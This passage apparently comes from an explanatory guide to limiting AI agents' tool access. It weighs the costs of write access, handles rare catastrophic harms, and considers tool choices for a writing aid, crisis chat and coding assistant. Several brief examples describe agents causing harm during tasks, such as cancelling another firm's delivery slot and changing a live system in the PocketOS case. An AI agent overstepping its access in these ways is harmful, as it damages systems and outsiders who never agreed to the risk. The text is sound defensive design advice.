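At $1,000 per harm, the version with write access still earns the company $10,000 a month more than having no agent, but $5,000 a month less than the read-only version. A manager who compares it only with having no agent might well call it a success. The useful comparison is with the next simplest design, which a company can make only if it tries that design.

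The threshold is also a rough estimate. If harms occur independently, 10 in one month is compatible with a long-run average of about 5 to 18 a month, at the 95% confidence level. Even if the read-only version's rate is exactly one a month, the threshold could be from about $230 to $1,050.

### When averages mislead

A company can underestimate the average cost of a harm when the most expensive harms are rare. Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 harms cost $100 each and the remaining one costs $1 million. The average is then about $1,100, far above the threshold, and write access loses the company about $5,900 a month in the long run. But there is a 90% chance that the 108 extra harms in the first year all cost $100, in which case the company would conclude that write access was earning it $3,100 a month.

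A favourable average isn't always enough to justify write access either. If only one harm in 10,000 costs $1 million, the average cost per harm falls to about $200, and the company gains about $2,200 a month from write access. But the chance of at least one million-dollar loss over ten years is about 10%. A large company could absorb that loss, but a small one would be accepting a one-in-ten chance of bankruptcy in return for about $26,000 a year.

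In practice, nobody knows whether the rate is one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues apply the precautionary principle to severe risks of unknown likelihood, which for them means evaluating such a risk carefully before taking it. They are writing about far larger disasters, but a small company that could lose its only database also faces a severe risk without knowing how likely it is. The company can't learn the rate from experience, because the first case might put it out of business. It is better off making the disaster impossible, for instance with a backup that the agent can't reach.

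The calculation also goes wrong when the harm falls on someone outside the company. If the agent cancels another firm's delivery slot, the company may lose nothing, so the harm may never appear in its figures. Adding an estimate of the other firm's loss corrects the total, but that firm still gets none of the savings. For actions that affect outsiders, a developer should therefore require a further safeguard besides a net gain, such as approval by a person who can see who will be affected.

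### Three products

A writing aid that shortens or corrects the user's text needs only a single model call and no tools, because everything the model needs is already in the context. Web search would be the most useful tool to add, since the model could check facts with it, but it would also bring strangers' text into the context and could put parts of a confidential draft into the search terms. Unless users mainly write about current events, the developer loses very little by leaving search out and asking them to check facts themselves.

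In a crisis-support chat, the greatest risk is that the model writes something harmful to a user who is in distress and may be in danger. Leaving out tools doesn't prevent that, so the developer has to address it through training, testing and supervision by qualified staff. The model doesn't need tools to show the local helpline number or a button that connects the user to a person, because ordinary code can always display both.

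A tool that let the model call the police or message a relative would be hard to justify. The relative might be the person the user is afraid of, and nobody can take back the message. But doing nothing in an emergency could let someone die, so if trained counsellors are on duty, a tool that only asks one of them to look at the conversation may be worth including. A false alarm would take a few minutes of a counsellor's time. The service would have to tell users beforehand that a person may read what they write. So there may be a better case for giving the riskiest of the three products one narrow tool than for giving the harmless writing aid any tools.

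A coding assistant gains the most from tools. Anthropic explains that an agent can use the results of automated tests to improve its work, though people still need to review whether the code meets the system's broader requirements. Tools for reading files, editing the project and running tests pass the six questions if they work in a sandbox and the project has a backup. A tool that changes the live system doesn't pass, as the PocketOS case shows, but the assistant can prepare the change for a programmer to apply. Credentials for live systems should stay outside the sandbox.

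### What would justify adding a tool later?

The best reason to add a tool is a record of failures that it would have prevented. If users of the email assistant often correct the proposed time because of something in another thread, search_mail would probably help, but it wouldn't if they mostly correct the tone. Requests for "more automation" are weaker evidence because they don't show which step fails.

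A developer can test a write tool without running it. The application records the call the model would have made and compares it with what the user did. If the model would have sent 1,000 replies and the user changed the date in 30 of them, automatic sending would have given about 3% of recipients the wrong date. This works well for the last step of a task but badly for an action in the middle, because the model's next step would depend on a result that never came.

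Even if N independent runs produce no severe harm, the true rate could be as high as about 3/N, at the 95% confidence level. To support a claim that fewer than one in 10,000 runs causes severe harm, the developer needs about 30,000 runs without severe harm in conditions that resemble future use. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that current tests of agents only partly reflect real conditions and can give different results after small changes in wording. For the most severe actions, a limit in the application's code is therefore better evidence of safety than a good test score.

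The developer can then add tools one at a time. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to begin with clearly defined, lower-risk uses before giving agents more autonomy and privileges. The email assistant could first get search_mail, then a tool that saves drafts, and eventually one that replies only to the original sender. Before adding each tool, the developer should decide what would lead to its removal, such as a single email to the wrong person, because a feature is harder to remove once users depend on it. The developer also has to repeat the tests whenever the model changes.
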